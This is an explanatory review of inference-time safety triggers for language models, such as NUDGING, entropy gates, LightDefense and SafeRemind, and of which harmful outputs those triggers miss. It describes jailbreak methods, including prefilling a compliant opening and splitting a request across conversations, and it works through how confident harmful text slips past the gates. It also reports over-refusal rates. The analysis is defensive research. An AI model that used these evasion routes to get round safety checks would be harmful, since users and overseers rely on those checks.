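# When safety interventions fire during language-model generation, and what they miss

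## Triggers, confidence and harm

An inference-time safety intervention changes or stops a language model's answer while the model is writing it, or just before or after. Safety training instead alters the model itself before release. Developers use both because each sometimes fails. In late 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts.

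Every safety intervention during generation needs a trigger, a rule that uses some signal to decide whether to act. Harmful text that does not set off the trigger reaches the user unchanged. The signal may be a second model's assessment, a forecast of how the answer will end, or the generating model's confidence in its next word. Confidence is the easiest of these to obtain, but its connection to harm is the least obvious.

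### How a model writes, and how to measure its confidence

A large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has written so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because each distribution depends on the tokens before it, one early choice can change everything that follows. For example, an answer that opens with "Sure" soon has little in common with one that opens with "Sorry".

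Two numbers summarise how confident the model is at a given step. The top-1 probability is the probability of the single most likely token. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the whole vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.105, or 0.095, and each of the others contributes 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.150, for a total of about 0.39 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the distribution flattens.

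| Next-token probabilities | Top-1 probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| 0.5, then fifty tokens at 0.01 each | 0.5 | 2.65 |

The second and fourth rows have the same top-1 probability but very different entropies, because top-1 probability doesn't reflect how the remaining half divides up. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for moving from single probabilities to entropy. The two measures rank the third and fourth rows in opposite orders. A rule that fires when top-1 probability falls below 0.45 would therefore fire on the third row but not the fourth, while one that fires when entropy rises above 2 nats would fire on the fourth but not the third. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out that the margin between the two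 leading tokens can also stay large while entropy is moderate. In the fourth row the margin is 0.49, although the entropy is the highest in the table.

Neither measure depends on what the tokens mean. The even split in the second row could be between "Sure" and "Sorry" at the start of a reply to a dangerous request. The entropy would be only 0.69 nats, yet the draw would determine whether the model complies or refuses. Entropy is nearly four times as high in the fourth row, but the fifty small probabilities there could belong to adjectives that would work equally well in a description of a beach, in which case the choice would not affect safety.

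Some practical details decide whether a published threshold, the value of the signal at which a trigger fires, means anything in another system:

- Some papers, such as *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), report entropy in nats, while others, such as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), use base-2 logarithms and so report bits. A threshold of 0.5 nats is 0.72 bits.
- The softmax formula in *ARES* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning models, divides the scores by a temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns the first row of the table into roughly 0.994, 0.003 and 0.003, and its entropy drops from 0.39 to 0.04 nats, though the model and the text are the same.
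- Outside users may not get the full distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the twenty most likely tokens, lumped the rest together as one "other" token, and judged the resulting entropy a slight underestimate. With a long flat tail the error is not slight: that method gives the fourth row 1.58 nats instead of 2.65.
- The most likely token need not be the one that the software draws. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), for instance, defines token confidence by the emitted token, which under sampling may be an improbable pick from a very peaked distribution.

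A trigger that evaluates a whole answer also has to combine the scores for its tokens. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, and any long answer looks improbable. Averaging the per-token entropies avoids this problem. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes that average as the simplest uncertainty estimate and notes that it requires only one generation. But an average can hide a single very uncertain step. In a 200-token answer with one step at 2.65 nats and the rest at 0.1, the mean is 0.11. Per-token measures also miss uncertainty about meaning, because a model may assign high probability to each token and still give answers with different meanings when asked the same question five times. Semantic entropy measures this variation, but it requires several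 complete answers per question, so it is poorly suited to a decision that must be made partway through an answer.

### Where a safety system can act

The earliest safety check is on the prompt. It can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict harm from the question alone. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because a reply can be polite and free of profanity and still give detailed instructions for something illegal.

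A check on the finished answer can use the whole text, but it makes the user wait. In *SoK*, a review of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that every method that inspects outputs causes this delay. If the service displays words as the model produces them, the verdict comes after the user has read the answer.

Checks can also run during generation. A check at every token can act before a harmful word appears, but a single token such as "mix" or "the" is very little evidence. Checking only at the end of each sentence or line provides more text to judge and interrupts generation less often. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates entropy only at the end of each line in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

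Some harm gets past checks at all of these positions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to hot-wire a car and splits the task across two conversations, asking in one how to reach the ignition switch and in the other which wires have to touch. Each answer is harmless by itself, so a check that covers one answer, or even one whole conversation, has nothing harmful to detect.

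### The trigger and the intervention are separate choices

The choice of when to intervene is separate from the choice of how. In the lighter version of *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a guard model, which is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, reads the prompt once. Depending on its assessment, the system either blocks the request or puts a short safety report in front of it and lets the main model answer. *CARE* (2025) sorts interventions during generation by whether they change sampling settings such as temperature, the scores from which the probabilities are computed, or the text in the model's context. Almost any of these interventions can follow almost any trigger. Replacing one token is much milder than blocking the answer, and a designer who expects many false alarms has good reason to prefer milder responses. Blocking also doesn't determine what the model should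 write instead, as Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*.

Separating the trigger from the intervention helps explain why a system failed. If harmful text reaches the user because the trigger never fired, that is a miss, and a better refusal message or a stronger reminder would not have helped. If the trigger fired but the model continued anyway, for example because the inserted report didn't affect its output, the intervention was too weak. The rate at which the complete system produces safe answers doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

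Published measures vary in how they count misses. Wang and colleagues define a Pass Guardrail Rate as the proportion of jailbreak attempts that a defence classifies as safe. For a defence that inspects prompts, this includes malicious requests that the model itself then refuses. Their Attack Success Rate counts only attempts that pass the defence and draw a harmful response from the model. As used here, a miss is a harmful output on which the trigger does not fire, and the trigger's recall is the share of harmful outputs on which it fires.

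The opposite error is the unnecessary intervention, where the output would have been safe without it. Wang and colleagues measure the false positive rate on benign queries, while Einbinder and colleagues check whether the unmodified model would have produced a safe completion, whatever the query. Suppose someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model is about to decline, but the system cuts in with its own refusal. This is a correct block under the first definition but unnecessary under the second, because the user would have received a refusal anyway. The second definition is stricter and harder to apply, since in practice it requires also generating the answer without the intervention. But it measures what matters to an operator, which is how often the system changes answers that needed no change.

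If the threshold is moved so that a rule fires on more outputs, the rule will miss fewer harmful outputs but interfere with more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the signal completely separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

### Four combinations of confidence and harm

An uncertainty gate is a trigger that fires based on the generating model's confidence. Most such gates fire when the model is unsure. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), for instance, brings in a second model when the top-1 probability drops below a threshold. Such a gate would work as a safety device only if the model were unsure when it produced harmful text. But both harmful and harmless text can be generated with high or low confidence, and it is easy to invent examples of all four combinations.

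| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | "Paris", after "The capital of France is" | A stock phishing email in which each phrase leads predictably to the next |
| **Unsure** | The first line of a poem about autumn | The opening of a reply to a request for a threatening letter, with the model evenly split between refusing and complying |

A gate that fires on uncertainty acts on the bottom row. It may catch the threatening letter, but it also interferes with the poem and misses the phishing email. A gate that fires on confidence catches the email but misses the letter and interrupts the sentence about Paris. How useful either gate is depends on how much harmful text falls in each row for a particular model, which can't be determined from the definition of entropy.

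Confidence is a property of the model's distribution over next tokens and measures how predictable the next token is given the text so far, whereas harm depends on what the text does once somebody has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks for the key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies. The answer can serve education and defence, but it can also inform a malicious actor. If a teacher and an attacker send the same prompt and receive the same response, the token probabilities are identical but the harm differs. Confidence can also change while the harm stays the same. Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of the next-token distribution without making a set of instructions any less dangerous to follow, and two models can assign quite different probabilities to the same harmful sentence.

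A link between confidence and harm may still exist in practice, because training can create one. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that safety-trained models have lower average entropy when they refuse than when they produce harmful content. One plausible explanation is that training has made refusals formulaic. If so, models trained differently may not show the same pattern. Formulaic text is also not necessarily good. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), which concerns factual truth rather than harm, found that a trained "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer, and that a model can also produce confident nonsense.

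Only an experiment can establish a link between confidence and harm. The experimenter collects outputs, has people or a separate classifier judge which are harmful, and compares the model's confidence on the harmful and harmless ones. A difference in average confidence is weak evidence that a confidence gate would work, because the two groups can still overlap too much for any threshold to separate them usefully. A threshold that works in one domain may also fail in another. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* set its thresholds on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and warns that they will not transfer directly to domains with a different mix.

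An uncertainty gate is still attractive. The model already calculates next-word probabilities at every step, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, reading the entropy adds no inference overhead. The gate also needs no labelled examples of harmful text.

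## Stepping in when the model is unsure: NUDGING

A base language model, which has only been pretrained to predict text, makes a poor assistant. When asked about password policy, the base version of Llama-2-70b answers in two short sentences and then goes on writing questions and answers of its own. Developers correct this with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, together called alignment, but they have to repeat the training for every size of model. In 2024, Fei and colleagues proposed NUDGING, an algorithm that avoids this training for large models. It pairs a large base model with a small aligned model that supplies a word wherever the large one is unsure.

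Several later uncertainty gates build on this design. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) names NUDGING as the closest work to its own.

### The algorithm

NUDGING has one main setting, the threshold for the base model's top-1 probability. The software repeats these steps until the answer ends:

1. The base model proposes the next 16 tokens.
2. If its top-1 probability stayed at or above the threshold throughout, the software keeps all 16 and asks for more.
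3. Otherwise the software finds the first position below the threshold, keeps the tokens before it and discards the rest.
4. The small model reads the prompt and the answer so far and writes a short continuation. The software keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes from there. If the small model's continuation reaches the end of the answer, the software appends all of it and stops.

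The small model contributes a whole word because single tokens led to worse answers on maths problems. The small Llama-2 model usually began these answers with "Sure", which the base model completed to "Surely". Whole words also let models from different families work together even if they split text into tokens differently.

The software has a second trigger, for repetition. If the base model has written more than 16 tokens since the last inserted word and the same passage already appears in the answer, the software discards the repeat and calls the small model. The base model must have stayed above the confidence threshold for that whole passage, or the gate would have interrupted it. So even in its original use the gate missed such repetition, and Fei and colleagues needed a rule that checks the text itself.

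### Evidence for the gate

Fei and colleagues compared three large base models with their aligned versions to find out where a base model needs help. They had the aligned versions answer 200 questions each from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and just-eval-instruct (open-ended instructions). At every token of those answers, they gave both models the same preceding text and checked where the aligned model's first choice ranked in the base model's distribution. They called the position alignment-related if that choice ranked below third.

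In the paper's example, the aligned model's first choice is "Let", with probability 0.9. The base model gives "25" a probability of 0.3, "Answer" and "The" 0.2 each, and "Let", in fourth place, 0.1. The position is therefore alignment-related, and a gate with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 would fire there because the base model's top-1 probability is 0.3.

The two models agreed at most positions, and the base model was usually confident when they did. When its top-1 probability fell below 0.1, their first choices differed more than 90% of the time. In the current version of the paper, a threshold of 0.5 captures over 80% of alignment-related positions, where the models disagree strongly, for Llama-2-70b on GSM8K. About 11% of all positions fall below that threshold, and the gate leaves the base model alone at the rest. The first version reported over 90% and fewer than 15%, respectively.

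Most of the experiments used thresholds below 0.5. On the standard benchmarks, the threshold was 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. For instruction following and safety, it was 0.4 for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and 0.5 for OLMo. Lowering the threshold can't capture more positions, so the recall measured at 0.5 is an upper limit for most of these tests.

The method worked well for its original purpose. Across eleven benchmarks, the Llama-2-70b base model averaged 33.8% alone and the 7b chat model 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the fully aligned 70b model's 56.7%. The gain did not fully carry over to Llama 3, whose small aligned model had already been trained extensively in maths and reasoning. That model scored 73.3% on GSM8K alone, but 68.5% when nudging the 70b base model.

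NUDGING's overhead depends on how the models are accessed. Through a commercial interface, users pay for base-model tokens that NUDGING then discards. The discarded share was 73.3% for Llama-2 on just-eval-instruct, 47.5% for Gemma-2 and 76.0% for OLMo. NUDGING still ran nearly ten times faster than averaging the two models' distributions, which requires calling both models at every token. With direct access, the software can store the computation for earlier text instead of repeating it, which reduces the overhead to about 15%.

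### The safety results

Fei and colleagues also ran the safety part of just-eval-instruct, which consists of malicious requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe).

| Large model | Base model alone | Small aligned model alone | NUDGING | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 3.51 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 1.97 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

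These are large improvements over the base models. When asked for the best way to kill a human being, Gemma-2-27b without NUDGING recommends a gun and repeats the exchange over and over. With NUDGING, the answer opens with "Cannot", declines, and points the user to mental health and emergency services.

But the small models scored a perfect 5.00 on their own. The experiment shows that a few inserted words can carry a small model's refusals into a large model's answers, but it doesn't show that the gate detects danger. Fei and colleagues left OLMo out of the safety comparison because its small aligned model scored lower than the large base model. With that pair, even if the gate opened at the right moment, the inserted word would be no safer than the one it replaced.

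The most likely explanation for the good scores is that the small model often supplies the first word. A base model is trained on questions followed by many kinds of text, so it is often unsure how a reply should begin. When the question is dangerous, the gate opens, the small model starts a refusal, and the most natural continuation for the base model is to complete it. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* cites earlier findings that the first few decoding steps strongly shape an aligned model's response. If this explanation is right, the gate opens at the start of a dangerous answer because the base model is unsure how to begin, just as it does at the start of a maths answer, where the small model writes "Sure," instead.

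That would protect users only while the model is unsure how to begin its answer. The requests in the examples are undisguised questions, and none of the paper's 13 tasks is a jailbreak benchmark. An attacker who can supply the first words of the answer removes the point where the small model would have refused.

### Stylistic positions and harmful positions

A method that "captures over 80% of alignment-related positions" does not necessarily catch over 80% of unsafe text, for several reasons.

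The small model mostly inserts formatting, such as "Great" or "1.", and transitions, such as "In" or "Here", although Fei and colleagues describe alignment as training a model to follow instructions helpfully and safely. The base model supplies most of the words that carry facts or reasoning. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) found much the same with an entropy trigger in two reasoning models. On maths and science questions, the tokens above its threshold were mainly function words and connectives such as "so", "but", "maybe" and "if". These are sensible places to correct reasoning, because a word like "but" can send an argument in a new direction. But in a set of dangerous instructions, the harm is usually in the content words that give the substance, the quantity and the order of the steps.

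The analysis also doesn't separately count positions where the base model was about to write something dangerous. Two of its three datasets cover school maths and general knowledge. The third covers open-ended instructions, but the published counts combine those positions with ones where the base model was about to leave out a greeting.

A separate count on the same answers would not have helped much, because aligned models wrote all of them, and a well-aligned model refuses dangerous requests. The comparison can therefore show how confident the base model is at each word of a refusal, but not how confident it is by the fifth sentence of a harmful answer, because the data contains no such answers. In use, a gate has to work on text that the base model has been writing, including text that has already gone wrong.

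Because of the cut-off at third place, the recall figure also leaves out some misses. Suppose that at the start of a reply the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55 and "Sorry" 0.40, while the aligned model's first choice is "Sorry". The base model's top-1 probability is above 0.5, so the gate stays closed, and under greedy decoding the answer begins with "Sure". The recall figure doesn't count this as a miss because "Sorry" ranks second in the base model, so the position is not alignment-related by the paper's definition.

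Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule relies on the base model alone and assumes that this model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its predictions are right. Even a well-calibrated model can be confident in a harmful continuation, though. Fei and colleagues suggest rules that also use the small model's distribution. Later gates, including the one in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), take up this idea.

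### A harmful answer that never opens the gate

The phishing email from the previous section shows the problem in numbers. Suppose a model is writing one and assigns these top-1 probabilities, invented for the example, to the opening words:

| Token | Top-1 probability |
|---|---|
| Your | 0.92 |
| account | 0.98 |
| has | 0.97 |
| been | 0.99 |
| suspended | 0.91 |
| . | 0.96 |
| Click | 0.93 |
| the | 0.95 |
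| link | 0.98 |
| below | 0.94 |

The lowest value is 0.91, so with a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 the small model never runs on the email, and under greedy decoding the base model writes every word. The same would happen with any text the base model predicts confidently enough, and fine-tuning on a narrow kind of document can produce such confidence.

A higher threshold would make the gate open at some of the ten positions, but it would also make it open more often in harmless answers. At 0.92 the gate opens once, just before "suspended", and at 0.95 it opens at four positions. In a harmless answer of 200 tokens, 22 positions would fall below 0.5 at the 11% rate that Fei and colleagues report. For illustration, we can assume that 62 fall below 0.92 and 80 below 0.95.

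The paper also provides a way to estimate the waste when the models run through a commercial interface. Each inserted word can cause the software to discard at most 16 base-model tokens. If R is the share of the final answer that comes from the small model, the share of base-model tokens that the software discards is at most

16 / (1/R + 15).

R was 15.7% for Llama-2 on just-eval-instruct, which gives a limit of 74.9%, close to the 73.3% that Fei and colleagues measured. The last column below shows the formula's results for the invented answer, with one inserted token at each flagged position.

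| Threshold | Phishing email: positions flagged | Harmless answer: positions flagged | Base-model tokens discarded, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 22 of 200 (11%) | 66% |
| 0.92 | 1 of 10 | 62 of 200 (31%) | 88% |
| 0.95 | 4 of 10 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 91% |

Quality would suffer as well. NUDGING performs well because the large model writes most of the answer. As the threshold rises, the small model writes more of the text until it writes all of it, which for Llama-2 means a benchmark average of 42.5% instead of 57.9%. Fei and colleagues found good results for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 and recommend 0.3 or 0.4. They also describe a failure on a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The OLMo base model was unsure at every token, so the small model wrote the whole reply and got it wrong.

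Even then, the extra interventions might not stop the email. At a threshold of 0.92, the small model supplies one word after "Your account has been", and "suspended" is as natural a continuation for an aligned model as for any other. The user would then receive the same email, though it would no longer count as a miss because the trigger fired.

### What later gates changed

Some successors still intervene when the model is uncertain, but less forcefully. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* uses entropy to choose the positions, then shifts the base model's probabilities instead of substituting a word. It does this with a value model, which scores possible continuations. BLENDIN, as *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes it, blends the two models' distributions in proportion to confidence. Part of the reason for caution is that guidance can make results worse. *To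 Intervene or Not* (2026) compared guided models with the unaligned base models across several model pairs and tasks, and found that guidance helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

Another change was to stop relying on uncertainty at the start of the answer. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a base and an aligned model take turns, but a fixed rule has the aligned model write the first token and decide where the answer ends. This rule does not protect the middle of the answer. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), which switches between pretrained, fine-tuned and aligned models, found that the aligned model wrote more of the beginning and end, and the other two wrote more of the middle. It warns that models without safety training could override the aligned model's guardrails.

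Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested an uncertainty gate against an attack. Their main base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already has instruction and safety training, and there is no small aligned model to help it. A reward model, which scores how good a response is, takes that role. The system works in segments:

1. The language model writes until its next-token entropy reaches a threshold, 1.5 in the safety tests. The text up to that point is one segment.
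2. The software calculates the gradient of the reward, an estimate of how the score would change if different tokens stood in the text, and uses it to pick a new opening token for the segment.
3. The language model rewrites the segment from that token. After up to eight versions, the software keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

The attack began each answer with "Sure, I can help with that." and let the model continue. This removes the uncertain first word on which NUDGING's safety scores probably depended. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in eleven categories, the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified 54.0% of the unprotected model's answers as unsafe. The new method lowered this to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% for generating 64 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The model's refusal rate on the safe prompts of XSTest, a test for excessive caution,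 also fell, from 6.0% to 3.6%. With a 3B model and a weaker reward model, the drop in unsafe answers was much smaller, from 67.8% to 59.4%.

When Lin and Zhang then replaced entropy with NUDGING's top-1 rule, the attack success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.0%. They take this as proof that entropy is the better signal, but they don't report how often the top-1 version intervened, so part of the difference could come from one version intervening more often than the other. Removing the gradient guidance had a larger effect, raising the rate to 38.0%.

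They also varied the entropy threshold on the first 100 harmful prompts. A lower threshold makes this gate fire more often.

| Entropy threshold | Inserted tokens, as a share of the response | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 2.00 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 8.5% | 30% |
| 1.50 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 1.25 | 11.6% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 16.2% | 25% |

Intervening more often helps at first, then stops helping. Between thresholds of 1.25 and 0.5, the system inserts 40% more tokens relative to response length, but a quarter of the attacks still succeed. We can't tell from these numbers whether the gate stayed closed in those cases or opened without the reward model finding a better continuation. To find out, we would need a record of where the gate fired in each of the 25 failures.

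The phishing email would also pass this entropy gate. Where the model is least certain, it assigns a probability of 0.91 to one token and 0.09 to all the others combined. Entropy is highest if that 0.09 is spread evenly. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that maximum is 1.36 nats, still below the threshold of 1.5 (assuming the threshold uses natural logarithms). If the 0.09 all belongs to one alternative, the entropy is only 0.30 nats, below every threshold in the table.

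The complete system might still stop the email, because the published pseudocode rewrites the first segment regardless of its entropy. An answer that never reaches the threshold is a single segment, so the software would try several new openings for it and the reward model would score each version. Any protection would then come from the reward model's assessment of the text, not from the entropy gate.

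Lowering the entropy threshold also assumes that uncertain positions are the right ones to target. Kim and colleagues tried inserting a reminder in reasoning models either when entropy was above a threshold or when it was below, and they got higher safety scores when it was below.

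## Two entropy studies that point in opposite directions

NUDGING and its successors intervene when the model is unsure. This suits a safety system only if harmful text tends to have high entropy, and two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. *Safety Instincts* found higher entropy in harmful answers than in refusals, which favours intervening when entropy is high. Kim and colleagues built a gate that intervenes when entropy is low, which cut the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 55% to 9.5%.

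The two results are compatible, because the studies measured entropy in different places and used it for different purposes.

### Refusals are more predictable than harmful answers

*Safety Instincts* tested four instruction-tuned models with 1,000 jailbreak attempts. It averaged the entropy of every token across each answer, then compared refusals with harmful answers.

| Model | Mean entropy, refusals | Mean entropy, harmful answers | Difference | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Refusals flagged if a gate catches 80% of harmful answers |
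|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.569 | at least 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.303 | at least 50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.528 | at least 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.476 | at least 32% |

The paper's explanation is that safety training repeats a small set of refusal phrases until the model produces them almost automatically. A jailbreak pushes the model away from those phrases into less familiar text, where entropy is higher. The token-level results fit this. Entropy was low from the first token of a refusal onward, but higher and more variable in harmful answers. It was lowest for words that decline or name a risk, such as "cannot" and "illegal", and highest for words that signal help, such as "Sure", "Here" and "steps".

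The averages differ clearly in all four models, but individual answers vary a lot. Dividing each difference by the paper's effect size gives the typical standard deviation within the groups. It is about 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B, almost as large as the difference between the means, and about 0.84 for Llama-3.2-3B, well above the 0.49 difference. Many harmful answers must therefore have lower entropy than many refusals.

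The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how much this overlap limits a gate. A gate that fires when an answer's mean entropy is above some threshold catches a share of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share of the refusals. The statistic is the largest difference between those two shares at any threshold. It would be 1 if some threshold separated the groups completely, and 0 if both groups had the same distribution.

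For Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the four, the largest difference is 57 percentage points. A gate with that difference might catch 75% of the harmful answers and flag 18% of the refusals, or catch 90% and flag 33%, and we can't tell which from the statistic alone. For Llama-3.2-3B the largest difference is only 30 points, so a gate that flags no more than 10% of the refusals can catch at most 40% of the harmful answers. Even these limits are slightly optimistic, because the threshold that works best on answers already collected usually does a little worse on new ones.

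The threshold would also have to differ by model. A value of 0.8 lies between the two means for Llama-3.1-8B but below both for Qwen2.5-3B, so a gate with that threshold would flag Qwen's average refusal.

### The comparison with helpful answers

*Safety Instincts* compares harmful answers only with refusals, so it doesn't test whether a gate would interrupt helpful answers to harmless questions. Those false alarms do more damage than flagging a refusal, because a user who is refused wasn't going to get an answer anyway. If helpful answers have entropy as low as refusals do, a gate could leave them alone, but if they have entropy as high as harmful answers do, it would constantly interrupt ordinary users.

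Some of the paper's other measurements suggest the second possibility. The words with the highest entropy also open most helpful answers. "Sure, here are the steps" could introduce a bread recipe as easily as instructions for a bomb. Also, before the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B any further, its responses to the training prompts had an entropy of about 1.4, nearly the same as the 1.413 for its harmful answers to jailbreaks. Yet this model resisted 84.7% of jailbreak attempts, so most of its responses to the training prompts were probably not harmful. This comparison is only tentative evidence, because the prompts and sampling settings may have differed between the two measurements. Measuring the entropy of the same four models' answers to a few hundred everyday questions would show which possibility is correct.

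*Safety Instincts* uses entropy as a training reward, not as a gate, so its method doesn't require the answer. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training rewards those with lower entropy than the rest of the group. After 30 training steps, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of attempts across 20 kinds of jailbreak, up from 84.3%. Two controls help show that entropy was responsible. Rewarding high entropy lowered resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%.

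The link between low entropy and refusal is therefore strong enough to train on. But training only has to rank four answers to the same prompt. A gate compares the entropy of a single answer with a fixed threshold, even though normal entropy varies between prompts. For example, a harmless poem and a harmless multiplication table would have very different average entropy.

When training went on too long, the models also began to refuse some harmless questions, so the researchers stopped at 30 steps. This side effect bears on the missing comparison because it suggests that low entropy marks refusals in general, whether or not the request should have been refused.

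### LightDefense: low uncertainty as a warning

A gate can also treat low uncertainty as the sign of danger. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, measure how uncertain the model is about a prompt, and strengthen their protection when that uncertainty is low. They don't use next-token entropy for this. Their system works as follows:

1. The software makes several variants of the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, adding meaningless tokens or changing the system message. It can also vary the temperature.
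2. The model answers the variants, and the software measures how similar the answers are.
3. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average similarity, so it is 0 when all the answers agree.
4. If the score is above 0.6, the model answers normally. Otherwise the software shifts the probabilities of the first three tokens towards the openings of refusals.

To find out which tokens open refusals, Yang and colleagues collected a refusal and an unsafe answer for each of 26 harmful prompts. They averaged the token probabilities at the start of the responses in each group, then subtracted the unsafe average from the refusal average, so the difference is positive for "Sorry" and negative for "Sure". The software multiplies these differences by a strength of 4 × e^(0.6 − score) and adds them to the model's own values.

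With these settings, the strength is zero above the threshold, 4 just below it, and about 7.3 when the score is 0. The correction grows as uncertainty falls, but most of the change happens in one jump at 0.6, so in practice the system behaves much like a switch.

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the uncertainty score and how harmful a prompt was. At 0.67, the threshold that best separated the two kinds of prompt, the score flagged 94.1% of harmful prompts and 7.9% of harmless ones. This 86-point difference is larger than the 57 points for the best model in *Safety Instincts*, and this study compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. At 0.6, the threshold used in the main experiments, the score flags fewer prompts of both kinds.

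The ablation is better evidence because it changes only the trigger. When Yang and colleagues applied a fixed correction to every prompt, Vicuna-7b answered only 62.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. When they used the uncertainty score to decide when to apply the correction, it answered 96.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 2% to 4%.

It is less clear what the score detects. Yang and colleagues measured harmfulness with Google's Perspective API, which rates text mainly for toxicity, so the correlation may not hold for a politely worded request for something dangerous. In their example, "Give me a guide to create news" scores 0.76. The harmful version scores 0.32, but it both asks for fake news and ends in a string of nonsense of the kind that automated attacks produce, and either change could explain the lower score.

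Yang and colleagues think that harmful prompts use specific, unambiguous wording, which makes the model less uncertain. Another explanation, which fits *Safety Instincts*, is that a safety-trained model that recognises a dangerous request may refuse every variant in much the same words. Its answers would then be similar, which would lower the uncertainty score. If so, low uncertainty indicates both a dangerous prompt and a safe answer, and the two papers only appear to disagree.

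The score also takes a lot of computation, unlike next-token entropy, because the model must generate several complete answers before starting on the real one. The paper's 1% overhead refers to the average time per generated token.

### SafeRemind: a reminder at confident moments

Kim and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. This thinking makes the models better at hard problems but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Removing it improves safety but destroys their ability to reason, so Kim and colleagues looked for a way to make the thinking itself safer.

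The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small open reasoning model, and kept 87 usable responses. The guard model Llama Guard 3 classified 49 of the final answers as safe and 38 as unsafe. GPT-4.1 then labelled each paragraph of the thinking as self-questioning, safe, harmful or neutral. Self-questioning paragraphs contain questions about whether the request might be dangerous or against policy. Safe paragraphs refuse or redirect the request, and harmful ones explore it or help with it.

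| Kind of paragraph | Share of thinking before safe answers | Share of thinking before unsafe answers | Average entropy just before the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-questioning | 15% | 4% | 1.296 |
| Safe | 22% | 5% | 1.482 |
| Harmful | 39% | 80% | 1.451 |
| Neutral | 24% | 10% | 1.549 |

Self-questioning was more than three times as common before safe answers, and it led directly to a safe answer more often than any other kind of paragraph. Entropy was also lowest before self-questioning. It averaged 1.473 before the other three kinds, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032).

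Kim and colleagues interpret a drop in entropy as a moment when the model commits to a line of reasoning. If it doesn't question itself then, it is unlikely to change course later, so they insert a question at that point. But the low entropy may have a simpler cause. The entropy before a paragraph measures how predictable its first token is, and self-questioning often starts with a stock word such as "Wait". Entropy may be low at these moments only because the model is about to write that word.

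Their system, SafeRemind, runs while the model is thinking:

1. The model writes tokens as usual.
2. When it finishes a line, the software calculates the entropy of the next token.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the software has not yet inserted a reminder, it adds one to the text.
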